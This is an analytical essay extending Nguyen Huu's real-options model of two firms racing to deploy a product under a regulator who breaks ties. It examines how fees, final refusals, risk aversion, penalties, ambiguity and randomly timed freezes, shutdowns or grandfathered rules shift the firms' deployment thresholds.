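The regulator is most biased when it picks firm one in every tie. Firm two can still lead by applying alone. In Nguyen Huu's solution, firm one deploys at 0.37 and firm two enters at 1.83. Firm one can't wait until 0.64, as the designated leader in Grasselli and colleagues' model does, because winning ties is worthless if firm two applies first. Firm one would wait if firm two were committed to staying out until 1.83, but firm two would apply as soon as firm one delayed past 0.37. Applying is safe for firm two because losing a tie only makes it the follower.

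Nguyen Huu calls the value of this privilege the preference option and finds that it equals L − F when leading is worth more than following, and zero otherwise. The option is worth nothing if the market opens at 0.37, 2.4 at 0.5 and 4.3 at 0.64. A firm in a gradually growing market therefore has no reason to pay for the regulator to favour it in ties, although it would pay up to 1.6 for a guaranteed right to lead.

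The two privileges are equally valuable between 0.64 and 1.37, where a designated leader would also deploy immediately. Above 1.37, a designated leader may prefer to wait, an option that a merely preferred firm lacks. The follower would arrive too soon if the leader deployed immediately, so the leader may wait for the market either to shrink, which would give it longer alone, or to grow large enough for two firms.

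*Investment Decisions in Finite-lived Monopolies* finds the same contrast when the first investor gets a monopoly for a fixed period. If firms compete for the monopoly, the first one invests sooner than in an ordinary two-firm market. But if one firm holds the leading role from the start, it may wait longer than a permanent monopolist would. To end a race, a regulator has to protect one firm from preemption, and favoring that firm in a tie doesn't do this.

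The finding that the firms cancel out a moderate bias depends on Nguyen Huu's choice of the random equilibrium over the two in which one firm applies for certain and the other does not apply. The argument for that choice, that identical firms should be treated identically, is much weaker once the regulator openly favours one of them.

Nguyen Huu's other argument, that only the random equilibrium survives small mistakes, appears to be wrong. Suppose that at 0.5 firm two is meant to stand back but applies by mistake in one round out of a hundred. Firm one still does best to apply. If firm one mistakenly fails to apply equally often, firm two still does best to stand back. The equilibrium in which the favourite always leads therefore also survives small mistakes, and two firms that know who the favourite is might easily settle on it.

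The choice of equilibrium greatly affects the payoffs. Suppose the regulator settles half of all ties in favour of firm one and admits both firms in the other half. Nguyen Huu then has firm one apply with certainty, and firm one's value at 0.5 is 3.9. If the regulator instead gives firm two a 1% chance of winning a tie outright, taken from the chance that both get in, Nguyen Huu returns to the random equilibrium and firm one's value falls to 1.5. Such a small change in the odds can hardly justify that drop. The prediction of which firm leads is therefore much less secure than the prediction that the first firm deploys at 0.37, which holds in either equilibrium provided that each firm expects the other to step in if it hesitates.

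### What would make a refusal matter

Real applicants can rarely reapply immediately after a regulator refuses them. The following calculations go beyond Nguyen Huu's paper by keeping the running example but giving refusals some consequences.

Suppose first that a refused firm only loses its turn. Its rival may apply next and, if approved, becomes the leader, leaving the refused firm to follow. Applying is then a gamble between leading and following. However small the chance of approval, this gamble is better than following for certain if L exceeds F and worse if L is below F. The threshold therefore stays at 0.37 even if the regulator rejects 99 applications out of 100.

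A fee changes this. Let each application cost 1, whether or not it succeeds, and let half of them fail. Assume also that either firm may reapply immediately, that the follower can enter later without applying, and that the firms do not apply at the same moment. Two applications are needed on average for each success, so becoming the leader costs an extra 2. The threshold is then where

L − 2 = F,

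and the leader's advantage reaches 2 at a market level of about 0.48. That closes some 40% of the gap between the ordinary race and the lone firm's 0.64. With the same fee, the threshold would be 0.42 if every application succeeded and 0.62 if only one in four did. The advantage of leading never exceeds 6.7 at any market level, so if success cost more than that on average, neither firm would want to lead at all, and each would wait for the other.

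The result depends on whether the second firm has to go through the same process. If it does, the expected cost of entry is 12 rather than 10 for both firms, which raises every threshold by a fifth. The first firm then deploys at 0.44. It gains less from waiting than in the previous case because the higher cost also delays its rival, which gives the first firm more time alone in the market.

Neither result depends on the regulator choosing at random. If the firms care only about averages, a regulator who accepted every application for a published fee of 2 would produce the same 0.48. The firms slow down because of the expected cost of getting permission.

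Refusal can also matter without a fee, if it is final. Suppose each firm may apply only once, the regulator rejects half of all applications, and a rejected firm can never enter. There is now something to be said for letting the rival go first, since it may fail and leave the market free. Write M for the value of a lone firm's option to deploy later, which is 14.1 × (Y/0.64)^1.71. Applying first is worth

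½ × [37.5Y − 10 − ½ × 44.7 × (Y/1.83)^1.71],

where the second ½ is the chance that the regulator eventually admits the follower. Letting the rival apply first is worth

½ × [½F + ½M].

The two are equal, at 2.0, when the market level is about 0.42. If the first applicant fails, the other firm no longer has a rival and waits until the market reaches 0.64. The firms should prefer this arrangement to the ordinary race. At a market level of 0.37, each firm's position is worth about 1.6, compared with 0.9 in the race, even though each has an even chance of rejection if it applies.

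Here the regulator does slow the firms down without charging them anything, but an equally strict, predictable regulator would slow them more. Suppose the regulator draws lots in the same way but announces at the outset which firms are eligible. With probability 1/4, both are eligible and race to 0.37 as usual. With probability 1/2, only one is eligible, and it waits until 0.64. In the remaining quarter of cases, neither may ever deploy. If the regulator instead keeps the results secret until the firms apply, the first firm deploys at 0.42 half the time, the second deploys at 0.64 a quarter of the time, and neither deploys in the remaining quarter. Excluding the cases in which the regulator rejects both, the average threshold is 0.55 with the announcement and 0.49 without it, because secrecy keeps both firms racing even when the regulator has already ruled one out.

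All these versions treat permission and deployment as a single act. If a firm could obtain permission early and deploy later, the risk of refusal would give it a reason to apply sooner, to leave time for a second attempt. The date of the first application would then be weak evidence of the date of deployment.

### The objections Nguyen Huu raises, and who has answered them

Nguyen Huu lists three shortcomings of the model. The most serious is that the regulator has a decision to make only when both firms apply at the same instant, because the model assumes continuous time and perfect information. Nguyen Huu calls for a new version of the standard game in which the firms' actions unfold over time.

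*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) partly answers the objection that the stopped clock may be a mathematical trick with no counterpart in ordinary time. Steg takes Fudenberg and Tirole's problem, in which the firms know how costs and profits will develop, and lets the firms act only on certain dates. For any such set of dates, there is exactly one equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy. As the dates move closer together, its outcome approaches the one Fudenberg and Tirole described, in which a single firm adopts at the preemption threshold. The stopped clock is therefore a fair approximation when firms can react to each other very quickly.

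Steg also finds equilibria in which the firms take turns, so that only one is ready to act on any given date. Such firms would never apply together while leading was still an advantage, so Nguyen Huu's regulator would have to choose between them even less often.

However, Steg's model has no regulator, and the approximation leaves out a slow one. If an authority collects applications for a year and then decides on them together, two firms can easily apply in the same window without intending a tie. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) still describes this kind of preemption as natural in discrete time but "hard to justify in continuous time". In continuous time, the firms' actions and reactions near the threshold collapse into a single event, which would also hide any effect of a regulator's procedure on them.

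Nguyen Huu's second objection is that the firms cannot influence the regulator's odds. In practice an applicant can improve its chances, for example by making its product safer, and Nguyen Huu suggests that the preference option could be used to value such efforts. In the current model, they are worth nothing to the applicant in a gradually growing market, because the option is worthless at 0.37. A firm would have a reason to invest in approval only if a refusal left it worse off, as in the examples with a fee or a final decision. Nguyen Huu also proposes making the regulator a third player with choices of its own.

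The remaining objection is that Nguyen Huu accounts for the firms' attitude to risk in the draw between them but not in the rest of their investment decision.

Few researchers seem to have taken up these invitations. The publisher's page for Nguyen Huu's article lists no citations, and the economics index IDEAS lists related work on rivals with private information but no direct successor. Private information might well make the regulator less important, because two firms with different costs, each unsure of the other's, would seldom reach their thresholds at the same moment. A regulator who only breaks ties would then rarely act.

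## Add the firms' attitudes to risk

So far the firms have cared only about average payoffs, but a regulator who decides at random also exposes them to risk. Nguyen Huu finds that firms that dislike this risk avoid colliding with each other but don't deploy any later, and the first still deploys at 0.37. Caution delays deployment only when the revenue, costs or penalties from deploying are uncertain. A firm that likes risk may deploy sooner under the same uncertainty. Rushing still means deploying at a lower threshold than a firm that has no rivals but has the same attitude to risk and faces the same rules.

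Economists describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, which converts a sum of money into a measure of how much the firm values it. The firm then chooses the option with the highest average utility, which may not be the one that pays most on average. Nguyen Huu uses

U(x) = −e^(−γx),

where γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. Each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, so the firm minds a loss more than it enjoys an equal gain. Consider a coin toss that pays either nothing or 10, the cost of deployment in the running example. It pays 5 on average. With γ at 0.1, its average utility is −½ × (1 + e^(−1)) = −0.684, which is also the utility of a certain 3.8. Economists call 3.8 the certainty equivalent of the gamble. It falls to 1.4 with γ at 0.5 and to 0.7 with γ at 1, which would be extreme caution in a business that stakes 10 on every deployment.

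This function has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the firm's wealth doesn't affect how it values a gamble. Nguyen Huu chose it for this property, which simplifies the calculation but also means that a company close to bankruptcy would value a gamble the same way as one with huge reserves.

### Cautious firms avoid each other

Nguyen Huu applies risk aversion only to what the firms cannot insure against, namely whether the rival will act in the same round and whom the regulator will pick. L, F and S are market prices. A firm can offset market swings by trading the asset that moves with the market, and the discount rate already accounts for that risk. The firm can therefore treat the three values as certain sums, with utilities l, f and s.

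Without a regulator, the earlier formula for each firm's probability of acting still holds, with these utilities in place of the market values:

p = (l − f)/(l − s) = (e^(γ(L − F)) − 1)/(e^(γ(L − S)) − 1).

In a market that opens at 0.5, L − F is 2.39 and L − S is 7.35. With γ at 0.1, p is 0.27/1.09, or 0.25, compared with 0.32 for risk-neutral firms. The first three columns of results below apply to this unregulated market. The last two show where each firm starts to prefer a tie to following under Nguyen Huu's biased regulator. That regulator picks firm one in half of all ties, firm two in a fifth, and both in the rest.

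| γ | Chance that a firm acts in a round | Average rounds until somebody acts | Chance that both deploy | Firm one accepts a tie from | Firm two accepts a tie from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 19% | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 14% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 8.6 | 3% | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 79 | 0.3% | 1.22 | 1.39 |

Nguyen Huu calls this behaviour "aversion for confrontation". Because collisions are rarer, each firm with γ at 1 earns 2.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for risk-neutral firms. The 2.7 is almost exactly what a firm would earn on average if a fair coin toss decided which firm led. Yet the firms consider themselves no better off, because at this level of risk aversion even a 0.3% chance of losing 3.4 cancels the gain. The certainty equivalent of the game remains 1.5, the value of following, so rent equalization holds at every level of risk aversion.

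With the biased regulator, a tie is itself a gamble. Firm two is indifferent when firm one's probability of applying, p1, satisfies

p1 × (q2 l + q1 f + qS s) + (1 − p1) × l = f,

which gives

p1 = (l − f)/(q1(l − f) + qS(l − s)).

Firm two's probability has q2 in place of q1. Nguyen Huu's printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator, which must be an error, because it would give a negative probability if the regulator always admitted both firms. As γ rises, the term with qS comes to dominate and the regulator's bias matters less. At 0.5, the firms apply with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.89 if they are risk-neutral, and 0.18 and 0.19 if γ is 0.5.

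Strong risk aversion evens out the two firms' chances of being the only applicant, which are 8% and 27% for risk-neutral firms at 0.5. Nguyen Huu concludes that it gives both an even chance of leading, but their final chances of leading, once the regulator has decided, are equal at any γ as long as both apply at random. Risk aversion widens the range of markets in which they do so, which can leave the favourite worse off. In a market that opens at 0.60, a risk-neutral favourite leads for certain, and its position is worth 5.9. Once γ exceeds about 0.10, the favourite would rather follow than risk a tie. Both firms then apply at random, and the favourite's position is worth 2.1.

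Both firms have the same γ in this model, and Nguyen Huu leaves unequal attitudes to later work. Extending the formula to unequal attitudes makes each firm's probability of acting depend on the other firm's caution, because that probability has to make the other firm indifferent. Suppose firm one has a γ of 1, firm two is risk-neutral, and there is no regulator. At 0.5, firm one acts with probability 0.32 and firm two with probability 0.006, so the cautious firm leads 98% of the time. Few people would expect that of real companies, which is another reason to give little weight to what the random equilibrium implies about who leads.

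The firms' attitudes to risk don't affect the first deployment in a market that grows gradually. A firm that prefers more money to less will choose the larger of two certain sums, however cautious it is, so l exceeds f exactly when L exceeds F, and l and f still cross at 0.37. In a market that opens above that level, cautious firms need more rounds before one of them acts, but the rounds take no time, so 79 of them cause no more delay than two. A regulator who tosses a coin doesn't deter cautious firms either, because even a firm that strongly dislikes gambles will accept one whose worst outcome is what it would get by standing back.

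The assumption that rounds take no time is riskier here than it was for risk-neutral firms. If each round took a week and the firms kept to the same probabilities, risk-neutral firms would take about two weeks to make the first deployment in a market that opened at 0.5, while firms with γ = 1 would take a year and a half. Companies that need time to observe and respond to each other might hesitate in a way that the model cannot capture.

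Caution does raise the threshold if applying costs money. In the earlier example with a fee, each application cost 1 and half of them failed, so becoming the leader cost an extra 2 on average and the threshold rose to 0.48. An unlucky firm might pay 5 or 6. The certain cost that a firm would dislike as much as this gamble is

(1/γ) × ln(e^γ/(2 − e^γ)).

With γ at 0.1 this is 2.1, and the threshold hardly changes. With γ at 0.5 it is 3.1, and the first firm waits until 0.55, whereas the threshold with a fixed fee of 2 would still be 0.48. If γ is above about 0.69, no firm would apply, however large the advantage from leading. In this example, unpredictability does delay deployment more than an equally strict, predictable rule would.

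### When firms cannot insure against the market

Many firms with a new product cannot hedge its revenue, because no traded asset moves closely enough with it. Chronopoulos, De Reyck and Siddiqui (2011), in *Duopolistic Competition under Risk Aversion and Uncertainty*, model a race between two such firms. Until a firm invests, it keeps the money for the project in a safe bond and earns interest. When it invests, it gives up that interest for an uncertain revenue. A more risk-averse firm needs a higher revenue before it invests, so risk aversion raises the investment thresholds of the leader, the follower and a firm without rivals.

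The figures below are for a leader that earns 1.5 times as much before a rival enters as after. They match a discount rate of 4%, although the text gives 5%. The risk-aversion measure applies to percentage gains and losses, so its values are not comparable with Nguyen Huu's γ.

| Volatility | Relative risk aversion | Threshold without rivals | Leader's threshold in the race | Second as a share of first |
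|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 4.91 | 3.62 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.39 | 4.03 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 9.43 | 6.74 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 13.73 | 9.99 | 73% |

Risk aversion raises the leader's threshold by 11% in the calmer market and by 48% in the more volatile one, but it raises the lone firm's threshold by nearly as much. Two cautious rivals therefore deploy later than two bold ones, and so might do less harm by society's benchmark, but they rush almost as much relative to an equally cautious firm without rivals. Chronopoulos and colleagues also prove that the race destroys the same fraction of the option's value at any level of risk aversion. The fraction left is (D2/D1)^β. In the running example that is 0.35^1.71, or 17%, which matches the ratio of the 0.9 that each racing firm's position was worth to the 5.4 for a lone firm.

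The charge for market risk in the running example already has a mild version of this effect. It raises the lone firm's deployment threshold from 0.60 to 0.64, and that of the first of two rivals from about 0.325 to 0.37. If investors demanded twice the charge, the thresholds would be 0.69 and 0.41. A regulator, or anything else that makes revenue after deployment riskier in a way that investors care about, could have a similar effect.

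Sendstad and Chronopoulos (2021), in *Strategic Technology Switching under Risk Aversion and Uncertainty*, apply the approach to green energy, where two firms can adopt an existing technology while a better one may arrive at any time. Greater risk aversion again delays investment. The prospect of a better technology also delays the first firm in a race, because it can bring the second firm in sooner and leave the first less time alone in the market.

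Their review of earlier work shows that risk aversion doesn't always cause delay. In a 2007 paper by Vicky Henderson, risk that a firm cannot hedge encourages it to invest sooner and lock in its payoff. Waiting is risky because the opportunity may lose value, and investing can end that risk. In the models where risk aversion causes delay, the firm takes on the risk when it invests. Unpredictable regulation should therefore slow a risk-averse firm if it adds uncertainty about what happens after deployment, and hurry the firm if it adds uncertainty about its prospects while it waits.

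A firm that can choose how much to invest has another way to limit its risk. De Giovanni and Iakimova (2023), in *Strategic capacity choice with risk-averse firms*, find that when the role of leader is assigned, a more risk-averse leader invests less but sooner, because a smaller project needs a smaller market to justify it. If the firms have to race for the lead, risk aversion still delays the point at which leading and following are worth the same.

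### A small chance of a large penalty

Penalties make deployment itself a gamble. The standard analysis starts with Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people weighing a gain against the chance and size of a punishment. Risk-neutral offenders respond only to the average penalty, so a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing them harder, keeping that average the same. This change deters risk-averse offenders more and risk-seeking ones less.

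The next table shows the certain payment that each kind of firm would dislike as much as the penalty. The risk-seeking firm's γ is −0.05, with the sign of the utility function reversed so that more money is still better. The last column is for a risk-neutral firm that owns only 20.

| Penalty | Risk-averse, γ = 0.05 | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking, γ = −0.05 | Risk-neutral, owns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
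| 5 for certain | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% chance of 10 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 10% chance of 50 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 5% chance of 100 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the risk-averse firm facing a 10% chance of 50, for example, the equivalent payment is (1/0.05) × ln(0.9 + 0.1 × e^2.5) = 15.0. In the running example, suppose that each firm runs this risk once, when it deploys, and adds the equivalent payment to its cost. All thresholds then rise in proportion to the cost. A penalty of 5 that is certain raises the cost from 10 to 15 and the threshold for the first deployment from 0.37 to 0.55. A 10% chance of 50 also gives a threshold of 0.55 if the firms are risk-neutral, but 0.92 if they are risk-averse and 0.44 if they are risk-seeking. An unpredictable regulator can therefore be much more or much less effective than a predictable one with the same average penalty. Rivalry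 still matters, because a risk-averse firm without rivals would wait until 1.6 when facing the same 10% chance of 50.

The direction of the effect for cautious firms is more reliable than its size, which depends heavily on the utility function. A firm with γ at 0.05 is only mildly cautious and would accept 4.4 instead of the coin toss for 10, but the exponential function makes it treat a 5% chance of losing 100 like a sure loss of 42.5. A function that allowed for the firm's wealth could give a very different figure.

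### Are firms that break rules risk-seeking?

*Certainty of Punishment*, a working paper on enforcement, describes conflicting evidence. In general crime data, raising the probability of punishment seems to deter more than raising its severity, while experiments find the opposite. In one such experiment, reported in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2012), an increase in severity deterred more than an equivalent increase in probability, as one would expect of risk-averse participants.

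Becker's framework implies that offenders who respond more to probability than to severity are risk-seeking. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* shows that this inference can fail if offenders who are caught also lose their gains. Suppose a firm gains 20 by breaking a rule and has a 10% chance of having to give up the 20 and pay a fine of 50. Its expected loss is 7. Making detection a tenth more likely raises that to 7.7, but making the fine a tenth larger raises it only to 7.5. Even a risk-neutral firm therefore responds more to the probability, because if caught it loses its gain as well as paying the fine. The same would apply to a firm that had to withdraw its product from the market.

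Evidence about businesses is more useful here than evidence about burglars. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2012) gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at companies regulated under the US Clean Water Act. They found that facilities were equally sensitive to the size and likelihood of a fine, roughly as a risk-neutral firm would be, and that corporate culture also affected compliance. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, a later study of wastewater from chemical plants, Earnhart and Friesen (2023) note that evidence on the relative effects of size and likelihood remains mixed. Neither study shows how a company would treat a penalty large enough to ruin it, and a firm that is risk-neutral about ordinary fines may be far from neutral about its survival.

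### When a firm has little to lose, or must win

Limited liability can make a risk-neutral firm behave like a risk-seeking one. The owners cannot lose more than the firm has, so a fine of 50 costs a firm with assets of 20 only 20. This is why the last column of the table is close to the one for the risk-seeking firm. Raising the fine from 50 to 100 would not affect this firm, but doubling the chance of the fine would double its expected payment. A regulator who relies on rare, very large fines may therefore have the least influence over firms with few assets.

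But the product may be one of those assets. In the running example, the leader's product is worth 10.9 at the preemption threshold and 21.7 in a market of 1.00. A penalty after years of success can take far more from a firm than one soon after deployment, so limited liability should matter most to firms that expect to be punished early or not at all.

A prize that goes mostly to the winner affects firms less uniformly. Suppose a firm has 18 and needs at least 15 to stay in the contest. A certain penalty of 5 would eliminate it, while a coin toss between no penalty and a penalty of 10 would give it an even chance of surviving, so it prefers the coin toss. A firm with 22 would survive the certain penalty but might not survive the coin toss, so it prefers certainty. Neither firm likes or dislikes risk in itself. An unpredictable penalty could therefore worry a firm that is comfortably ahead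 and encourage one that is only just in contention, which is a problem if the second firm is also more tempted to rush.

### When nobody knows the odds

All these calculations assume that firms know the probabilities, but a regulator could keep them secret or have no settled policy. Economists call uncertainty about probabilities "ambiguity". Experiments typically find that people dislike it, and economists often model this dislike by assuming that people act on the worst probabilities they consider possible.

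Hellmann and Thijssen (2016), in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, study a race between two firms, at least one of which is unsure how fast the market will grow. A leader may fear slow growth because it lowers profits, or fast growth because it brings the follower in sooner. They show that slow growth is always the worst case if the follower's entry costs the leader only a modest share of its profit. Otherwise, fast growth becomes the worst case once the market is large enough. In the running example, where the leader loses 65% of its profit when the follower enters, a small amount of doubt would make fast growth the worst case at a market level of about 1.58, far above the preemption threshold.

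In their numerical examples, the unsure firm's investment threshold rises with its doubt, and the firm may lose the lead to a rival with higher costs. In the published version, Thijssen and Hellmann (2018) conclude that ambiguity reduces the pressure to preempt and can even raise the firms' value.

These results concern market growth, but the same method applies to penalties. Suppose two firms know only that the chance of a penalty of 50 lies between 0 and 20%. If both act on the worst case for their own costs, they treat the penalty as a cost of 10. The first deployment then happens at a market level of 0.73, compared with 0.55 for risk-neutral firms that know the chance is 10%. Here too, the leader might instead fear a low chance of a penalty, because that would bring its rival in sooner. In the running example, a zero chance becomes the leader's worst case only above a market level of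 about 1.33, so this concern should not affect the first deployment. Keeping the chance secret might still fail if a confident firm assumes it is close to zero, because the penalty would then hardly slow that firm.

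## Let the intervention arrive at a random time

Nguyen Huu's regulator is unpredictable only about who may proceed, but many real rules arrive at unpredictable times. Random timing can make two rivals deploy earlier or later. In the running example, the first firm normally deploys at 0.37. If there is a 10% chance each year of a rule that blocks new systems but spares existing ones, the firm deploys at 0.28. If the rule also shuts down existing systems, it deploys at 1.33.

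Such a rule also changes how a firm without rivals behaves, so a lone firm facing the same rule is a poor benchmark for rushing. In this section, rushing means deploying below 0.64, the threshold for a lone firm that expects no rule.

### Put the risk into the price of waiting

Let the hazard rate h be 0.1 a year, so the average wait for the rule is ten years. The hazard is constant, the firms' actions don't affect it, and investors require no extra return for bearing this risk. These assumptions are not in Nguyen Huu, but the calculations below keep that paper's parameters.

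A firm that waits now runs the risk that the rule arrives first and closes the option to deploy. A promise to pay 1 when the market reaches a higher level x, provided the rule has not yet arrived, is still worth (Y/x)^β today, but β now solves

½ η² β (β − 1) + (r − δ) β − (r + h) = 0,

with r + h in place of r. With the numbers filled in, this is

0.02 β (β − 1) + 0.0033 β − 0.13 = 0,

and the positive solution is exactly 3, since 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13. Without the rule β was 1.71. A promise to pay 1 once the market has doubled falls from 0.31 to 0.125, because the rule may well arrive before the market doubles.

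A firm deploys when the value of its revenue reaches K × β/(β − 1). This threshold was 24.1, or 2.4 times the cost, and falls to 15, or 1.5 times the cost, when β is 3. So the risk of losing the option always makes a firm less patient, but whether it deploys sooner depends on how the rule affects its revenue.

### A freeze that spares existing systems

Suppose the rule permanently forbids new deployments but leaves deployed systems alone. A deployed system then keeps its full value of 37.5Y. A lone firm deploys when 37.5Y = 15, at Y = 0.40 instead of 0.64.

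With two rivals, the follower gets 0.35 of the revenue and enters when 0.35 × 37.5Y = 15, at a market level of 1.14 instead of 1.83. The values of following and leading are

F = 5 × (Y/1.14)³,

L = 37.5Y − 10 − 27.9 × (Y/1.14)³.

They are equal at 0.28, barely above the 0.27 at which a permanent monopoly would break even.

The reason is easiest to see at 0.28. If no freeze is expected, a leader there expects to lose 1.8 when its rival enters, so leading is worth −1.3 and following is worth 0.6. The prospect of a freeze cuts the expected loss to 0.4, because the rule will probably shut the rival out before it enters and make the lead permanent. It also cuts the value of following to 0.07. The change therefore comes mostly from protecting the leader and less from the fear of exclusion.

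A freeze can have this effect on a race even if it never threatens a firm waiting in an empty market. Suppose the regulator won't impose a freeze until somebody deploys, and the hazard after that is the same 10% a year. A lone firm then runs no risk of a freeze while it waits, so it holds out for 0.64. But L and F depend only on what happens after the first deployment, so two rivals still race to 0.28. Each has a strong reason to deploy first, because a freeze could then keep the second firm out.

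### A shutdown that spares nobody

Now let the rule end the revenue of deployed systems and also close the option to deploy. Revenue that may stop at any moment has to be discounted at δ + h, so a deployed system is worth

Y/(0.0267 + 0.1) = 7.9Y.

Every formula from the freeze carries over with 7.9 in place of 37.5, so every threshold is 4.75 times higher. A lone firm deploys when 7.9Y = 15, or Y = 1.90. With two rivals, the first deploys at Y = 0.28 × 4.75 = 1.33 and the follower enters at Y = 5.43.

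The next table repeats both calculations for other hazard rates.

| Hazard per year | Average wait | Freeze: lone firm | Freeze: first of two rivals | Shutdown: lone firm | Shutdown: first of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.45 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.90 | 1.33 |
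| 50% | 2 years | 0.32 | 0.27 | 6.42 | 5.28 |

Racing firms respond to a possible freeze even when it is unlikely to come soon. At a hazard of 5%, the first deployment has moved most of the way from 0.37 to the floor of 0.27. But the response to a possible shutdown keeps growing as the hazard rises.

The expected loss of revenue slows the firms, so the 1.33 should not be credited to unpredictability. A tax announced in advance that took 79% of revenue would also leave a system worth 7.9Y, and under that tax the first rival would wait until 1.74. The random shutdown slows the firms less than this tax because it can take away the option to deploy as well as the revenue.

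### How much turns on the exemption

Rules usually add a cost to a technology rather than ban it, and the regulator has to decide whether systems already in use must bear that cost. Grandfathering those systems is usually easier politically and can seem fair to firms that invested under the old rules, but it also rewards firms for deploying before the rule arrives.

Suppose the rule, again with a hazard of 10% a year, makes each system pay 5 for compliance. Once it is in force, deployment costs 15, and a lone firm's option to deploy is worth

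R = 21.1 × (Y/0.96)^1.71.

Before it arrives, the option is worth R plus a term in Y³ for the chance of deploying first. Deploying is worth 37.5Y − C. With an exemption, C is simply 10. Without one, C also includes the present value of paying 5 at a random date, 0.1 × 5/0.13 = 3.8, which makes it 13.8. At the threshold the values of waiting and deploying must be equal and must also rise at the same rate, which gives

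75Y − 3C = 1.29R.

For the race, the same steps applied to leader and follower give these conditions for L = F:

- with an exemption, 37.5Y − 10 = 88.2 × (Y/2.75)^1.71 + 15.0 × (Y/1.52)³
- without one, 37.5Y − 13.8 = 88.2 × (Y/2.75)^1.71 + 6.3 × (Y/2.41)³

| Rule expected | Lone firm | First of two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Charge of 5, existing systems exempt | 0.53 | 0.34 |
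| Charge of 5, nobody exempt | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The exemption alone decides whether the same charge, with the same hazard, hurries the firms or slows them.

Firms may not know in advance whether they will be exempt. If the earlier rule banning new systems spares existing ones with probability g, a deployed system is worth Y × (1 + 3.75g)/0.127, which runs from 7.9Y when g is zero to 37.5Y when g is one. The first rival's threshold returns to 0.37 when g is about 0.70, so two rivals hurry only if they think an exemption is more than 70% likely. For a lone firm, the cutoff is 52%. Credible doubt about grandfathering is therefore enough to stop it from encouraging a rush, even if the regulator doesn't rule it out, but a government that has always exempted existing products would struggle to create that doubt.

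A cut-off date in the past works even better. If the eventual rule exempts only systems deployed before today, no firm can gain the exemption by hurrying, so firms have the same incentives as under a rule with no exemption. The regulator can still protect firms that invested before anybody mentioned a rule.

The opposite of grandfathering is a rule that destroys systems deployed before it arrives and leaves all other firms free to deploy afterwards. A lone firm that could deploy only once and faced this rule at a hazard of 10% would never deploy before the rule arrived, however large the market. By waiting, it would avoid the loss and still be able to deploy later.

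### Taxes and subsidies that change without warning

Economists have long known that a random policy can speed up investment. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) compared a tax that drifts continuously, like the market in the running example, with one that stays constant and then jumps. When the tax can jump, the expectation of a switch reduces the gain from delaying, and firms may invest sooner as uncertainty increases. In their 1994 working paper, they argued that jumps are the realistic case, because tax rates tend to stay constant for many years and then change a lot at once.

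The title of their paper asks whether random tax policy discourages investment. In the running example, the answer seems to depend on what the firm would lose by waiting. A tax credit that a firm collects when it invests is like the freedom to deploy before a freeze, because the firm keeps the benefit if it acted before the policy changed but misses out if it waited.

Models of renewable energy support this reading. In *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk* (2021), a higher probability that the government will withdraw a subsidy makes a firm invest sooner but build a smaller plant. When a cut also applies to existing plants, as when a government retroactively lowers a guaranteed electricity price, a higher probability of a cut makes investors less willing to build. Hagspiel, Kort and Wen, in *Green Technology Investment*, summarise the wider literature as finding that firms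 delay to wait for a favourable change in policy and hurry to avoid an unfavourable one. That summary fits rules that spare existing investments, because a firm can't avoid a change by investing early if the change will also apply to what it has already built.

Most of these models contain a single firm, and a race can alter the result.

### A hidden rival as a random intervention

The closest thing to a randomly timed rule in the literature on races is the unexpected arrival of a third company. *Optimal Investment Decisions for Two Positioned Firms Competing in a Duopoly Market* (Armada, Kryzanowski and Pereira, 2011) models two known firms competing for two places in a market while an unknown rival may take one of them at any time. According to *Entry deterrence and hidden competition* (Lavrutich, Huisman and Kort, 2014), the follower in this model invests sooner and the leader later when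 a hidden rival is more likely.

For the follower, a hidden rival is exactly like a freeze, since either one ends its chance to enter. In the running example, with a hazard of 10%, the follower's threshold falls to 1.14 in both cases. The leader's position is quite different. A freeze would make its monopoly permanent, and the hidden rival would end it. A leader's revenue, before allowing for the known follower, is worth

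Y × (1 + 0.1 × 0.35 × 37.5)/0.127 = 18.3Y,

compared with 37.5Y under the freeze, and leading becomes as good as following only at 0.67. The hidden rival thus delays the first deployment past the lone firm's 0.64, and the freeze brings it forward to 0.28, although the follower's problem is identical in the two cases. Anyone who looked only at how a rule affected the second firm would miss this.

Using an earlier version of the hidden-rival model, Pereira and Armada (2004), in *The Optimal Decision to Invest in a Duopoly Market*, found instead that the leader's threshold first falls and then rises as the hidden rival becomes more likely. In their numerical example, with a cost of 40, a hazard of 20% lowers the leader's threshold from 2.37 to 1.49 and the follower's from 7.64 to 3.59. But their equation for the leader includes only the profit lost at the moment the hidden rival enters. Lavrutich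 and colleagues count all the profit the leader will lose from then on, as the situation requires. With that correction, the same hazard raises the leader's threshold from 2.37 to about 2.87. The correction doesn't affect the follower's threshold.

Lavrutich and colleagues also let firms choose how much capacity to build, so a leader can build a large plant to discourage the follower from entering soon. Such deterrence is harder when a hidden rival is likely, because the follower is more eager to enter, and the two known firms may enter together. A rule that threatened to close a market to newcomers could similarly make the follower more eager to enter.

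### When firms know the date but not the content

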